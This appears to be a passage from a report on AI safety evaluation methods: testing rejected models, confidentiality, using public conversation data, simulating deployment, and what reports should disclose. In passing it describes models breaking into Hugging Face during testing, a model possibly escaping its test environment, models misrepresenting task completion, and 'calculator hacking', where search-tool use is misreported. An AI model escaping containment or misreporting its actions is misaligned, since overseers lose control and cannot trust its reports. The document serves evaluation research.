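Extra testing is affordable for most outputs. Dobi and colleagues report that AI labelling costs about 95% less than human labelling, and they still have people label a random part of each day's sample to check the AI's accuracy. Expert testing of models is much more expensive. A developer that sends ten models a year to experts could add one rejected model for roughly a tenth more. The developer would learn little from one model in the first year, but would learn more as results accumulated.

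Running a rejected model is also more dangerous than testing a blocked output. Testing a blocked output offline doesn't expose users to it, although reviewers may have to read dangerous or disturbing material. If the screen blocks a request before the model replies, the developer has to generate the reply in a secure environment. A rejected model can cause harm during the test itself, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. A helpful-only version is also a valuable target for theft. Bowen and colleagues think strong security and restricted access can manage that risk. I would be wary of relying on those measures for a model that might escape its test environment, so bounds are the safer choice there.

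Companies have good reason to keep some results confidential, because details of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least say publicly whether a model crossed a set threshold. Companies would give the full methods and results to government AI safety institutes, which would publish summaries. Bowen and colleagues also want the institutes to have access to pre-mitigation models so they can check the companies' claims.

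User conversations are private too, but outsiders can sometimes use public ones instead. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the rates of bad behaviour were within a factor of about three of those in private traffic. The errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting whether a task was complete, because WildChat contains little of that work.

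Development sets also stop resembling real use as users and models change. A random bypass sample avoids this if the developer keeps drawing it from current traffic. A fixed set needs regular replacement, and *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* supports including ordinary conversations in the new set as well as difficult ones. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, simulations based on representative traffic predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

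Using recent conversations doesn't remove every prediction error. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each behaviour would remain as common as before was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web search tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI's researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real tools, which newer conversations wouldn't fix.

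### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge how much filtering affected a result if the developer reports:

- the admitted share at each stage, with the number of cases behind it;
- the screen's scores for admitted and rejected cases, or at least the average and standard deviation for each group;
- the number of attempts that each model or prompt had at the screen, including failed ones;
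- any changes made between attempts, especially training on the screen's questions or similar ones;
- the population that the results describe, including any users or types of traffic left out, and the sampling probabilities if some cases were more likely to be tested than others.
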